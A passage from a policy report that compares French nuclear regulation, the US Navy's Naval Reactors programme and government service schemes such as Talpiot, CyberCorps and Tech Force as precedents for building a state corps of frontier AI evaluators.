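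One recent decision shows what each body contributed. In October 2021, during a ten-yearly inspection of a reactor at Civaux in western France, EDF's experts found cracks in the pipes that inject cooling water in an emergency. The cause was stress corrosion, the combined effect of mechanical strain and a corrosive chemical environment on a vulnerable metal. Nobody had expected it in this stainless steel. The cracks were very hard to detect without cutting out the pipe, and nobody knew how fast they would grow. During 2022, EDF shut down 12 reactors to examine them and make preventive repairs.

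At ASN's request, EDF presented its explanation in February 2022, together with an inspection plan and an improved ultrasound method. ASN immediately sent parts of the file to IRSN and to its permanent group of outside experts. In April IRSN advised caution about the ultrasound method, which ASN was still reviewing. EDF had also claimed that a reactor would stay within its safety limits even if two of the injection circuits broke completely. IRSN checked this with its own calculation tools and agreed in July. ASN approved EDF's strategy at the end of that month.

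The experts kept raising doubts after the approval. In September IRSN recommended closer monitoring of oxygen in the pipes, because oxygen might help cracks start and spread. In October the permanent group questioned EDF's estimate of how fast the cracks grew and warned that repeated heating and cooling might extend them. In December EDF submitted a plan for 2023 to 2025, which it revised at ASN's request and which was approved in March 2023.

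EDF discovered the corrosion problem and proposed most of the solutions, as the operator of a complex machine usually will. IRSN could check EDF's most important claim because it had its own software and years of research on this type of corrosion. The safety service of 1973 would have had to ask the CEA. A government AI evaluator would similarly need to be able to rerun a company's tests, which even a well-trained corps could not do without computers, tools and access to the model.

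### Shared training and capture

Regulators are captured when they come to serve the industry they supervise. Critics of state corps expect this to happen because engineers will go easy on old classmates and on companies that may one day employ them. The events of the 1970s fit this expectation, but the corps may not have been the main cause. Mining engineers were never dominant in the French nuclear industry, despite Guillaumat's prominence. Roger names four people who handled almost all the work on earthquake safety in the 1960s: a seismologist in Strasbourg, an engineer from the bridges corps at EDF, and a geologist and a graduate of the École polytechnique at the CEA. He describes none of them as a mining engineer. They had worked together for years on the same reactors, which would have created loyalties in any small group of specialists.

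The corps also provided the regulator's leaders, both when the regulator was weak and after it became strong. By Lacoste's later years the regulator had several hundred staff, legal powers and independence from the Ministry of Industry, none of which the engineers of 1973 had. This suggests the regulator was weak in the 1970s mainly because it had few staff and belonged to a ministry that wanted reactors built quickly. The comparison is imperfect because Chernobyl had changed public opinion and France had almost finished building its reactors, so a strict regulator interfered less with the government's plans than it would have in 1974.

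Shared knowledge can also make a regulator tougher. ASN kept its own department of experts on pressurised equipment, the corps's traditional field. These engineers could judge a manufacturer's claims about a pressure vessel themselves, without waiting for another institute's assessment. Fugit and Piednoir report that manufacturers regarded some of the department's decisions as harsh.

The effect of inspectors' career hopes is harder to judge. Messulam left the safety service after four years and later worked for the national railway, SNCF. From 1990 to 2001 he also sat on the permanent group for reactors as an independent expert. A corps whose members work in many industries can supply reviewers like him, who understand reactors but do not earn their living from them. Neither he nor Mangeon and Pallez count the inspectors who later worked for EDF or Areva. This omission matters because many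 mining engineers eventually move to the private sector.

People close to the system also wrote much of its history. Mangeon and Pallez were affiliated with Mines ParisTech, the corps's school, and Mangeon was also affiliated with IRSN. Roger did his research inside IRSN, whose press was due to publish his book. Messulam took part in the events he describes. They are well informed and often critical, but they may be inclined to favour expert dialogue.

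### Merging expertise with decision

In February 2023 the French government proposed merging IRSN into ASN. According to *Nuclear safety in France* (2023), the proposal was an amendment to a bill for speeding up reactor construction. Parliament left the merger out of the law it passed that June, and a Senate committee asked for a study of it. Parliament approved the merger in 2024, and the combined authority, ASNR, began work in January 2025.

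Supporters argued that the merger would make the experts more independent. Yves Bréchet, a former high commissioner for atomic energy, pointed out that IRSN answered to government ministries and earned part of its income from contracts with EDF, whose reactors it assessed. ASN, by contrast, answered to no ministry. He also thought IRSN had a near monopoly, because whenever ASN consulted other experts, people suspected it of trying to bypass IRSN. In his view, several overlapping bodies had produced "paper safety" and had made EDF feel less responsible for its own plants.

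Fugit and Piednoir were more concerned about staffing. Nuclear safety experts are scarce, and a larger organisation could offer them better careers. France had about 550 people in its safety authority for 56 reactors, while Canada had about 950 for 19. But the French figure omits IRSN, where between a quarter and a third of the 1,760 staff worked on reactor safety and preventing major accidents. Including them gives France 18 to 20 people per reactor, still well below Canada's 50, although a standardised fleet should need fewer. The two rapporteurs supported a merger but insisted that it would succeed only if the new body had more staff than the old ones.

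Roger opposed the merger because he thought it would damage the discussions between experts. Under the old system, EDF's engineers talked at length with IRSN's before IRSN gave its opinion. The permanent group then gave a separate opinion before ASN decided. In a merged authority, the same conversations would lead directly to a ruling, so EDF's engineers would have a reason to say less. Roger also feared that the authority might always back its own scientists, or soften their findings to suit industry. Scientists who expected their findings to be softened might exaggerate the risk to begin with.

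Others worried more about the public. Nuclear Transparency Watch, a European network of campaigners and experts, said other countries admired France for having an expert institute that was not responsible for the final decision. In December 2024, Lorino warned that the reform could be a significant step backwards after decades in which the public had gained a larger role in nuclear safety.

Finland and South Korea have separate technical support organisations, whereas the American regulator both assesses safety and makes the decisions. The timing of publication of experts' analyses may matter as much as the structure. Fugit and Piednoir wanted the merged authority to go on publishing these analyses, but only at the same time as its decisions. Outsiders would then learn of an expert's disagreement too late to influence the decision, which is a real loss if the regulator is under political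 pressure.

### Differences between reactors and AI models

French nuclear inspectors have always had an advantage that most AI evaluators lack, because EDF needs the state's permission to build and start a reactor. Even in the 1970s, this meant EDF had to answer questions about safety. Most countries have no licence to withhold from an AI model. AISI depends on companies' goodwill, so its staff have a reason to avoid offending them, regardless of who trained the staff or where they hope to work next.

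Frontier AI developers are also mostly private and foreign. In the 1970s the French state owned the nuclear operator and employed both the experts and the regulator, so it could push them all towards a compromise. The British and French governments have no such power over an American AI company, but they also have less reason to protect one, and their officials are less likely to have gone to school with its managers. Officials would still hope for well-paid jobs at the company, and a government with a national AI company to promote would be closer to the French state's position in the 1970s.

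Speed is probably the largest difference. EDF's reactors belong to a few standard series and run for decades, so an engineer who understands one can use that knowledge for a whole career. Getting from the first cracks at Civaux to an approved inspection plan took 17 months. If AI models kept improving at the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the cyber tasks they could complete would become about 12 times longer in that time. France took 33 years to turn its small safety service into an independent authority, and for many of those years the service relied on experts from the organisations it was supposed to check. An AI corps would need its own experts, tools and legal powers within its first few years.

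## How the US Navy trains the engineers who oversee its reactors

The US Navy had a nuclear-powered submarine at sea less than seven years after it set up an office to develop one. That office became the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, known as Naval Reactors. It is responsible for 97 reactors and has about 500 people at its headquarters in Washington. Private companies make most of the equipment and run the laboratories that design the reactors. The headquarters engineers, many of them recruited straight from university, decide what the companies must build and whether to accept the result. Naval Reactors is a closer precedent for a corps of AI evaluators than the French corps, because the state formed it quickly around a new technology. However, the Navy was buying the machines that its engineers judged, which gave it far more power over the companies than any AI evaluator has.

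### From Oak Ridge to the Nautilus

In 1946 Congress gave the new Atomic Energy Commission sole responsibility for developing atomic energy. The Navy sent Captain Hyman Rickover and several other officers and civilians to the commission's laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn how reactors worked. Physicists understood the theory, but nobody had built a reactor that could power a ship. In August 1948 the Navy put Rickover in charge of a new Nuclear Power Branch, and by 1949 he had arranged for the Navy and the commission to run the work jointly.

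Rickover recruited his engineers without waiting for a school to train them. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program's official account (2025) describes a staff of people who had studied at Oak Ridge, others who had already served in the Navy, and top nuclear engineers just out of college. They learned much of the subject while supervising the companies that were inventing it. Rickover also paid for two competing designs, a Westinghouse reactor cooled by pressurised water and a General Electric reactor cooled by liquid metal. The first went to sea in the submarine Nautilus in 1955 and the second in the Seawolf in 1957. The Seawolf's reactor worked, but the Navy came to prefer water and has used it in every nuclear warship since. What Rickover's engineers learned about the basic design therefore stayed useful, unlike much of what AI evaluators know about elicitation.

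Ten years into the programme, the Navy operated four nuclear submarines and was building an aircraft carrier with eight reactors, according to Seapower's *Naval Reactors Celebrates 75 Years*. Like France's nuclear safety service, Rickover's office started with a handful of people, but he controlled the contracts, so the contractors' experts had to answer his questions.

### Recruiting and training the headquarters engineers

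Naval Reactors recruits its headquarters engineers as students. The current entry rules, the U.S. Navy's *Program Authorization 100B* (2025), require a technical degree with at least a B in every technical, mathematics and science course, including a year each of calculus and physics. Applicants must be American citizens and normally under 30 when they become officers. Headquarters engineers interview them on technical subjects, and the director, a four-star admiral, decides whether to accept them. Rickover conducted the final interviews himself for three decades and was notorious for provoking candidates to see how they reacted. France's Corps des Mines, by contrast, has admitted students on their final ranking alone.

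Successful applicants receive a salary and have no military duties while they finish their degrees. The U.S. Navy's recruiting brochure *Nuclear Propulsion Officer Candidate* (2025) advertises more than $230,000 over 42 months, plus a $30,000 bonus on selection. Undergraduates who want to be headquarters engineers can join up to two and a half years before graduating. At the brochure's average rate, the Navy would pay the earliest entrants about $164,000 in salary, or $194,000 with the bonus, before they began naval training. This is almost exactly the annual pay that IFP budgets for one technical specialist at the American AI testing centre.

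The training takes about ten months. According to the U.S. Navy's careers page *Naval Reactors Engineer*, new officers spend five weeks learning to be officers, nine weeks at headquarters and two weeks at a training reactor. They then take six months of postgraduate courses at the programme's own Bettis Reactor Engineering School, near Pittsburgh, and finish with about three weeks at a shipyard. Back at headquarters, they work under a supervisor and continue studying for another six months. Nearly all of this concerns reactors, whereas trainees in the Corps des Mines take only four months of technical options in three years.

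Engineers must serve five years on active duty from the day they become officers, and three more years that can be in the reserves. Training takes the first ten months, so the Navy gets a little over four years of work at headquarters, including about three and a half after the supervised period. A civilian AI corps with the same terms would lose many of its evaluators long before they had the ten years' experience that AISI associates with its hardest cyber tasks.

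The obligation is also harder to escape than the French one. A company that wants a young French mining engineer can cover the repayment, but an American naval officer cannot resign early without the Navy's consent. Students who drop out for non-medical reasons before becoming officers may have to serve two years as enlisted sailors, starting with basic training. Few machine learning graduates would sign such a contract, and a civilian agency would have trouble enforcing one.

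Even the Navy has to pay people to stay beyond their service obligation. Submarine officers who stay on as department heads, a more senior job on board, can earn an additional $40,000 a year, probably because too few would stay without it. The Navy's recruiting material gives no retention rate for headquarters engineers, and it cites demand from civilian employers as a reason to join. Some engineers leave the service but stay at headquarters as civilians, so the programme keeps part of the experience it has paid for.

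Naval Reactors also controls the training of the sailors who run the reactors, and has qualified more than 158,000 operators since it began. Officers take 24 weeks of graduate-level classes and then train for another 24 weeks on a working reactor. Every nuclear-trained officer must later pass an engineering examination set by headquarters, and anyone who is to command a nuclear-powered ship must first complete a course there. The headquarters engineers therefore deal with crews who understand the reactor well enough to report a fault accurately.

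### How headquarters controls its contractors

Naval Reactors' headquarters staff of about 500 is too small to design or build a fleet of reactors, so laboratories and contractors do that work. Nearly 8,000 people work at the programme's two main laboratories, Bettis and Knolls. The government owns the laboratories, and a contractor, currently Fluor Marine Propulsion, operates them. A second contractor buys the major components and checks their quality. More than 1,000 firms support the programme, and six shipyards with about 70,000 employees build or maintain the ships.

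The headquarters engineers make all the major technical decisions. They write the standards and specifications, review the laboratories' designs, and approve or reject them. This makes them informed buyers. But rejecting a defective heavy component can delay a ship, because a replacement takes four to eight years to make, so the engineers need to know when a defect is serious enough to justify the wait.

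Headquarters also relies on the Bettis and Knolls laboratories for calculations and experiments it could not do alone. The laboratories have about 16 staff for each person at headquarters. Unlike the French expert institute, which earned part of its income from EDF, they work only on naval propulsion and have no other customer. The small state corps might be much less useful without this large contracted workforce.

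Naval Reactors stations its own staff, called field representatives, at the laboratories, training reactors, shipyards and main contractors, so it does not rely on what the contractors choose to report. The representatives watch the work as it happens and report to headquarters, and site managers have no authority over them. A representative at a shipyard can compare a procedure with what the workers do, and can tell headquarters about a problem before the yard has decided how to present it. The Department of Energy's *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (2026) covers the representatives in its section on personnel, next to the contractors' health and safety council, so their work probably includes employee safety.

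Resident staff see a site's ordinary operations, while an inspector who visits once a year, as French mining engineers did with boilers, sees a site that has had time to prepare. But resident staff also spend years among the people they watch and may come to share their view of what is normal. Naval Reactors limits this danger by leaving the major decisions to engineers in Washington, who do not work alongside the shipyard's managers every day.

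### The director's protected term

Rickover ran the programme for more than 33 years. Allies in Congress pressed the Navy to promote him and made it very difficult to remove him by normal military procedures. This protected the programme's independence, but the protection depended on Rickover personally. On the day he left, 1 February 1982, President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 to preserve the structure he had built.

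The order, printed in the U.S. Code, puts one director in charge of the programme in both the Navy and the Energy Department, which had taken over the Atomic Energy Commission's part. The director can be a civilian or a naval officer but must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion. The term is eight years, and the Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Energy can shorten or extend it only if both agree. The president must approve each new appointment. The director has direct access to both secretaries and can warn them of a problem without an intermediate official's permission.

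The order also makes the director responsible for nearly every stage of a reactor's life, including research, design, purchasing, inspection, certification, operation and disposal. The director sets and enforces safety standards, oversees the training schools, and has a say in choosing everyone who supervises, operates or maintains the reactors.

A later president could have revoked the order, so Congress passed a law in 1984 to keep it in force until another law changed it. Congress repeated this rule in 1999, when it moved the programme into a new nuclear security agency within the Energy Department. In December 2025, it moved the provision to another title of the U.S. Code.

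This protection has limits. The order does not require the secretaries to give a reason for dismissing a director, and a president who wanted a director gone could tell both to agree. It also does not stop a director from leaving early. Admiral John Richardson served only from 2012 to 2015 before the Navy promoted him to its top post. But his two predecessors each served eight years, and the American AI testing centre has changed directors more than once since 2024. A director who expects to stay eight years can start training people who will take five years to become useful, and will probably still be there to deal with the consequences of a bad decision.

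### The safety record

By December 2024 the programme's reactors had run for a combined total of more than 7,600 years and had carried ships over 177 million miles. Naval Reactors reports that it has never had a reactor accident, or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment.

A record with no accidents does not prove that the risk is zero. If accidents were independent and equally likely in every reactor-year, 7,600 years without one would be compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with a rate of up to about one accident per 2,500 reactor-years. At that rate, a fleet of 97 reactors would have an accident roughly every 26 years. The true rate is probably lower, but we can't tell from these data how much lower. The calculation also treats 33 different core designs as one.

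The record also depends on what counts as a "reactor accident". The Navy lost two nuclear submarines, the Thresher in 1963 and the Scorpion in 1968, with everyone aboard. Naval investigators thought flooding on the Thresher had probably caused an electrical failure that shut down the reactor, leaving the submarine without the power to reach the surface. The reactor did not melt or explode, so the loss does not count as a reactor accident, even though the crew died partly because they could not restart the reactor in time.

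Outside studies give the programme's claims some support. Researchers at Yale, New York University and Johns Hopkins examined the health of submariners and shipyard workers, and the latest Johns Hopkins study covered more than 370,000 workers. By the programme's account, none of these studies found a cancer risk linked to radiation. NASA has also tried to learn from the Navy. Its *NNBE Progress Report* (2003) describes how a NASA team spent the second half of 2002 studying the submarine safety programme that the Navy created after the submarine Thresher sank, and then visited Naval Reactors several times in 2003.

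It is harder to tell how much of the record is due to the corps. Naval reactors are smaller than those in power stations, and the Navy kept to one basic type. It also had an unusually strong reason to avoid accidents, since the crew live a few metres from the reactor and depend on it for air and power. Careful training and inspection must have helped, but we can't know how the programme would have done without them.

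### Failures and criticisms

The programme's most embarrassing failure was cheating among its instructors. In February 2014 a sailor at the training reactors near Charleston, South Carolina, reported that someone had offered him the answers to a qualification examination. Investigators found that senior enlisted sailors who worked there as instructors had been sharing answers for at least seven years. The Navy expelled at least 34 of them. As far as anyone knows, the reactors ran safely throughout. The instructors may have known their jobs anyway, or the examination may have been a poor measure of whether they did. An AI corps that promoted people by written examination would be open to the same cheating, and it would have to rewrite its questions much more often than the Navy does.

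Rickover's conduct showed how a strong official can become too close to a contractor. He was famous for attacking shipbuilders over their prices and workmanship, but in 1985 the Navy censured him for accepting gifts worth about $67,000 over many years from General Dynamics, which built submarines for the programme. He said the gifts never influenced his decisions, and his quarrels with the company make this plausible. But the Navy had given one man exceptional control over contracts, design and safety, and it discovered the gifts only after he retired.

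Critics also object that Naval Reactors regulates itself. Its director is responsible both for getting reactors built and for deciding whether they are safe, two duties that France spent decades separating. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at the Energy Department's weapons sites, has no authority over the naval programme. Defenders can point to its record and to the advantage of having one person clearly responsible. Rickover insisted that unless you could name the person responsible for a failure, nobody had really been responsible. Both arguments have force, but an AI evaluator should not also be in charge of building models, since companies already have plenty of reasons to release them.

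The dispute is hard to settle because much of the technical information is classified, and independent engineers cannot check the designs or the full list of faults. The US makes exceptions for close allies. Britain has had access to the technology under a 1958 agreement, and Naval Reactors is now helping Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Australian crews will go through the American training and serve aboard American submarines. AI evaluators would face a milder secrecy problem, because they could not publish instructions for a cyberattack or a company's trade secrets.

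The Energy Department spends roughly $2 billion a year on its share of the programme, which doesn't include the Navy's spending on ships and crews. That money covers research and reactor design as well as supervision, so it is a poor guide to what an AI corps would cost. It does show that the 500 engineers at headquarters are a small part of what makes the programme work.

### What an AI corps could copy

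The protected term would be the easiest part for a government to copy. It could appoint the head of an AI testing body for eight years, require technical experience, and allow dismissal only if two ministers agree. This would help the head build a staff, which takes time. It would not by itself have made public the American results on DeepSeek-R1, which stayed inside the government for months. Executive Order 12344 gives the director access to ministers but no right to publish, so an AI law would have to add that right.

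Part of Naval Reactors' technical authority could carry over to AI evaluation. The head of testing could have the final decision on whether a test was sound, what it showed and how confidently to report it, and no official without technical training could alter the finding. Naval Reactors can also refuse a pump because it ordered the pump, but an AI evaluator could refuse a model only if a law made release depend on approval.

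Resident staff might be the most useful part of the Navy's approach. An evaluator who worked inside an AI company could see internal test results, watch how the company elicited a model's abilities, and learn about a new model months before its release. The evaluator would then depend less on what the company chose to hand over. This arrangement would require the company's consent or a law compelling it, and the evaluators would need strict rules about gifts and later employment. They should also rotate between companies and send their evidence to colleagues elsewhere for a decision, because AI companies can offer them far more than a shipyard could offer a naval engineer.

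Much of the rest depends on the Navy being the only customer. The Energy Department pays for research and reactor design, the government owns the laboratories, and Naval Reactors sets the specifications. If the Navy turns down a submarine reactor, the supplier can't sell it to the public. Frontier AI developers have millions of customers besides the government. A government can set conditions when it buys models for its own armed forces, but the company can sell the same models to everyone else without meeting them.

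The Energy Department's experience suggests that even a willing government may find the Naval Reactors model hard to copy. Krahn (1996), in *Naval Reactors (NR)*, proposed the model as a way to improve the management of technical staff across the department. He had worked at Naval Reactors headquarters from 1979 to 1983 and later joined the staff of the safety board for the weapons sites. By 1996 Naval Reactors had been part of the department for nearly 20 years, but the board was still writing about the department's "technical personnel problem".

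## Schemes that trade training or a fixed term for government service

A government can adopt parts of the corps model without creating a full corps. Israel's Talpiot programme gives a few dozen gifted conscripts a science degree and then keeps them in military research for six years. The American CyberCorps pays for cybersecurity degrees for students who promise to work for the government afterwards. In 2021 a federal commission proposed a Digital Service Academy, a civilian counterpart to the military academies, but Congress never created it. The US Tech Force, launched in December 2025, hires engineers who are already trained and expects many of them to leave after two years.

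As far as is publicly known, none of the four schemes tests frontier models. They are still useful precedents because each lacks different parts of the corps, which gives some idea of which parts a government could do without.

### Talpiot

The Israeli military started Talpiot in 1979. The 1973 war had shaken its confidence in its technical lead, and two professors at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, Felix Dothan and Shaul Yatziv, proposed training a small group of the country's best young scientists to develop new weapons. Some military leaders doubted that so few people could justify the expense.

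Talpiot selects recruits at the end of secondary school. *Start-Up Nation*, a 2009 book by Dan Senor and Saul Singer, describes a first round of about 2,000 pupils, the top 2 percent in the country. About 200 of them pass tests, mostly in physics and mathematics, and then take two days of aptitude and personality tests. Talpiot now admits about 50 people a year.

The recruits spend a little over three years on a degree at the Hebrew University, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science. They are soldiers throughout, and train with different branches of the military to learn what each one needs. Instructors give them real problems with little guidance. One group worked on the back pain that vibration caused in helicopter pilots. They cut a hole in the back of a simulator seat, put a pen against the pilot's back, filmed the marks it made, and used the measurements to redesign the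 seat. Designing an AI evaluation is a similar task, because the designer has to find a way to measure a danger before anyone can act on it.

After the degree, the military's research and development directorate assigns each graduate to a unit for six more years. A member therefore serves about nine years, roughly three times as long as other male conscripts. Six years of work from a trained scientist is at the low end of what the French state gets from a mining engineer, but more than the US Navy gets from a headquarters engineer who leaves at the first opportunity.

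Senor and Singer counted about 650 graduates in the programme's first 30 years. Graduates include Marius Nacht, a co-founder of the security company Check Point, and Elon Lindenstrauss, who won the Fields Medal in mathematics. Critics in Israel have called the programme a failure because most graduates leave the military after their nine years and few reach its senior ranks. This seems too harsh, since the programme was meant to produce new technology rather than senior officers.

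Good independent evidence on Talpiot is scarce. The popular accounts rely heavily on interviews with graduates and officers, and much of the graduates' military work is secret. The success of its alumni is also weaker evidence for Talpiot than it appears, because teenagers who pass such a demanding selection process would probably have done well anywhere. A fair test would compare graduates with candidates who narrowly failed the final round.

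Talpiot is hard to copy mainly because it depends on conscription. An Israeli 18-year-old who turns it down will usually have to serve in the military anyway, so joining adds about six years to their service, and no company can hire them in the meantime. A British or American student of the same ability can go straight to university and then to an AI company. A civilian government could copy Talpiot's selection tests and practical exercises, but it would have to offer something else to make people stay.

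### How CyberCorps works

The United States has used scholarships since 2001 to try to get a similar commitment from civilians. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research, runs the scholarship program, CyberCorps, with the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency. NSF's *CyberCorps Scholarship for Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026) counts 6,146 students since the first class of 31. In recent years, about 340 to 480 have joined each year.

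NSF gives grants to universities, 106 at the last count, which choose the students. Students must be citizens or permanent residents and study full time for a degree focused on cybersecurity. A little over half take a master's, about 40 percent a bachelor's and only 3.5 percent a doctorate. The scholarship covers tuition, a living stipend and professional expenses for up to three years. The scheme cost about $72 million in the 2025 financial year.

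In return, graduates owe the government cybersecurity work for as long as their scholarship lasted. They must start within 18 months of graduating and finish within five years. At least 70 percent of them are supposed to work in the federal executive branch. The rest can teach, or work for other public bodies or certain research organisations that serve the government, such as MITRE, but not for ordinary government contractors.

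A graduate who doesn't serve has to repay the scholarship. If they don't repay it, the money becomes a federal student loan with interest running from the date of the award, and the Treasury can collect it. Under rules NSF issued in 2023, graduates can ask for more time or for release from the debt, but NSF grants release only for death, total and permanent disability or extreme hardship.

For most of its history the scheme seems to have worked. More than four fifths of the graduates who found posts between 2015 and 2025 did so within six months. The National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic spying and code-breaking, hired 846 of them, more than any other employer. In OPM's evaluation, 72 percent of supervisors said CyberCorps graduates were better employees than others in similar jobs. This is only moderate evidence of quality, because OPM helps run the scheme and supervisors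 may overrate people they chose themselves.

How long the graduates stay is less clear. OPM surveyed 440 people who had finished their obligation between one and eight years earlier. Nearly half had left their first position within three years, and 15 percent had stayed in it for five years or more. These are not true retention rates, because some of those who left will have moved to better jobs in government and the most recent graduates had not had time to stay for five years. Even so, an obligation of two or three years is far too short to produce specialists for the hardest cyber tests.

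### Graduates without posts

CyberCorps obliges its graduates to work for the government without guaranteeing them a job. Agencies can hire them without a competition, which makes recruitment easier, but each agency decides whether it has a vacancy. When the Trump administration froze hiring and cut the federal workforce in 2025, many students could not find the government jobs they still needed to meet their obligations.

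Agencies' demand for graduates was already weakening before the freeze. The programme's job fair in early January 2025 drew 946 students, up from 835 the year before, and 338 agency representatives, down from 426. Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025) reports that agencies including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services withdrew job offers from February. The organisers then cancelled the next annual fair. The NSA, the biggest employer of CyberCorps graduates, also stopped hiring under a Pentagon order of 28 February. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Letter to SecDef re Cyber Service Academy* (2025) quotes the order from the intelligence agencies' careers page.

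OPM advised the students to "get creative" and look for state and local jobs, which were also scarce. One student at Indiana University already owed more than $100,000 from an earlier degree and would owe another $150,000 if the scholarship became a loan. About 250 students organised to seek help from lawyers and members of Congress. Several participants told CyberScoop that they regretted joining. Professors nominate students for the scheme, and a former White House official warned that they might stop nominating good students if it could leave those students in debt.

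NSF's official placement rate does not show most of this. It was 95.3 percent in October 2025, but it excluded 410 graduates who were still within their 18 months and looking for a post. With them included, 88 percent of all graduates had found one. A few graduates are always looking, and many of the 410 may yet succeed. But in the past most found work within three months, and 410 is about as many people as the scheme enrols in a year, so the freeze had probably left a large part of a class without posts.

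The government did soften the terms. According to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM to pursue ‘mass deferment’ of deadlines for CyberCorps students* (2025), OPM promised to work with NSF to extend the deadlines all at once after that autumn's government shutdown ended. MeriTalk's *OPM NSF defer job obligations for CyberCorps graduates amid shutdown* reports that OPM had not yet moved any scholars into repayment. The scholars avoided immediate debt but still needed jobs. NSF also stopped enrolling new students in autumn 2025 and resumed in January 2026.

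Federal hiring picked up during 2026. In August OPM told agencies to centre their staffing plans on technical recruitment. *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (Newhouse, 2026) reports a goal that at least a third of outside hires should be early-career. In November the White House announced that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main federal cyber defence body, had added more than 200 people and expected to hire over 400 more. But MeriTalk notes that the agency had recently been nearly 1,000 people below its January 2025 size. Graduates who took private jobs in the meantime may not want to come back, and the Indiana student had already decided never to work for the government.

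CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has urged the government to make hiring less uncertain for CyberCorps graduates and do more to keep them. Both steps would matter even more for AI evaluators, because thousands of federal, state and local bodies need network security staff but very few test frontier models. If the main testing centre stopped hiring for a year, its trainees would have almost nowhere else to serve.

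### The Digital Service Academy and its substitutes

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed a scheme much closer to a corps, the United States Digital Service Academy, in its final report in March 2021. Congress had created the commission in 2018 to study what AI meant for national defence, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The academy would be an accredited university, independent within the federal government, that taught subjects such as AI, software engineering and cybersecurity. Students would pay no tuition and would owe five years' work as civil servants. The commission planned to start with a class of several hundred and asked for tens of millions of dollars to cover the first years. Private donors could also contribute.

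Congress never authorised the academy. It held no decisive vote on the proposal, so the reasons are partly inferred. One is that the academy would have been slow to produce graduates. If Congress had approved it in 2021 and it had opened two years later, its first class would have finished a four-year degree in 2027. It would also have had to recruit AI professors, who are as scarce as the graduates it was meant to produce. And American universities already taught these subjects well, so paying students' fees there was easier than building a campus.

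Congress instead used the defence authorisation act for 2023 to create a scholarship programme at the Pentagon, the Cyber and Digital Service Academy, which has no campus and pays for degrees at existing universities. In a May 2025 letter, Senator Gillibrand put the cost at more than $100,000 a year for each student and warned that the hiring freeze would send most of the graduates to private companies. A campus would not have protected them, because they would still have needed the Pentagon to hire them.

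Congress also asked NSF in 2022 to study a scholarship scheme for AI. NSF decided to extend CyberCorps and renamed it CyberAICorps. The scheme now covers the security of AI systems as well as the use of AI in cyber defence, and graduates can fulfil their obligation in either AI or cybersecurity work. MeriTalk's *NSF Announces First CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service Awards* lists 14 universities that received the first grants in July 2026. A student who began a two-year master's that autumn would graduate in 2028.

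CyberAICorps could become a source of AI evaluators. Researchers at three universities have been using CyberCorps money to develop courses on subjects such as AI alignment and how models resist manipulation. Florida State University has presented work on training people to attack AI models. A few CyberCorps members already describe themselves as cyber range engineers or AI security researchers, which is relevant work even if it doesn't involve frontier models. But most of the projects NSF described in July are about defending networks, and graduates trained in that will still need to learn elicitation.

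### The US Tech Force

The Tech Force recruits engineers without first funding years of study. OPM set out to hire about 1,000 of them, mostly early in their careers, for two years each. The programme also takes on managers who go on unpaid leave from their companies to work for the government. It follows the U.S. Digital Service, which in 2014 began bringing technologists into government for short terms.

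OPM vets the applicants centrally and puts the successful ones on lists from which any agency can hire. FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies* describes the first three lists, which held just over 700 people. One had 353 software engineers, another had 201 data scientists, and the third had product managers and a few more engineers. The Treasury's chief information officer said he had already recruited more than 100 people and called them probably the strongest group of technical talent the government had ever assembled.

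Tech Force recruits took time to start work. OPM began sending candidates' names to agencies in about April 2026. By May agencies had hired roughly 200 people, but only 10 had started. About 60 had started by June and about 500 by mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). The White House also puts the number at nearly 500. One federal official complained of lengthy onboarding. Another wrote on LinkedIn that the legal preference for veterans had made hiring difficult, and his agency put him on leave for a time.

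Reaching half the target in 11 months is still fast compared with any of the training schemes, and the Tech Force now has about as many people as Naval Reactors has at its headquarters. But Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* (2026) puts the government's recent net loss of technologists at about 16,700, so the 500 engineers replace roughly 3 percent of them. The people who left also took their knowledge of government systems with them, and the new engineers will spend part of their two-year terms learning it.

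The engineers' main job is to modernise government computer systems. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, told Fox Business that the aim is to identify each agency's major modernisation projects and use technology and AI to complete them. Neither OPM nor the White House has announced that any of the engineers test frontier models, but an agency could give one of them this work. The Pentagon started its own branch, the War Force, in June (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*), and Kupor has since promised more recruitment for particular departments (Robles, 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*). A specialised group for AI testing would fit this pattern, although attracting senior specialists might require the $400,000 salaries that the government can now offer for up to 400 national security posts.

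The Tech Force's links with industry would be awkward for a testing body. FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners* reports that the partners include OpenAI and xAI. The partner companies provide training, nominate their own employees for temporary service and promise to help members find private-sector jobs afterwards. These links do little harm if an engineer is rebuilding a tax system, but an engineer testing OpenAI's models might be hoping for a job there, or even be on leave from the company.

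### Which part of each scheme did the work

| Scheme | Who selects | Training | Service | Size | How members get a post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talpiot | The military, by tests at about 18 | Degree of just over 3 years | 6 years after the degree | About 50 a year | The military assigns one |
| CyberCorps | Universities | Up to 3 years of a degree | As long as the scholarship | About 340–480 a year | Graduates find their own |
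| Digital Service Academy (proposed) | The academy | Degree | 5 years | Several hundred in the first class | In the civil service |
| Tech Force | OPM, then the hiring agency | Short programmes during service | 2 years | About 500 in the first 11 months | Agencies hire from shared lists |

Talpiot's success probably came mostly from how it selected its students. Other Israelis study physics at the same university, but very few have passed the same tests. The service obligation then kept graduates in military research for six years, which was possible because the military always had a post for them.

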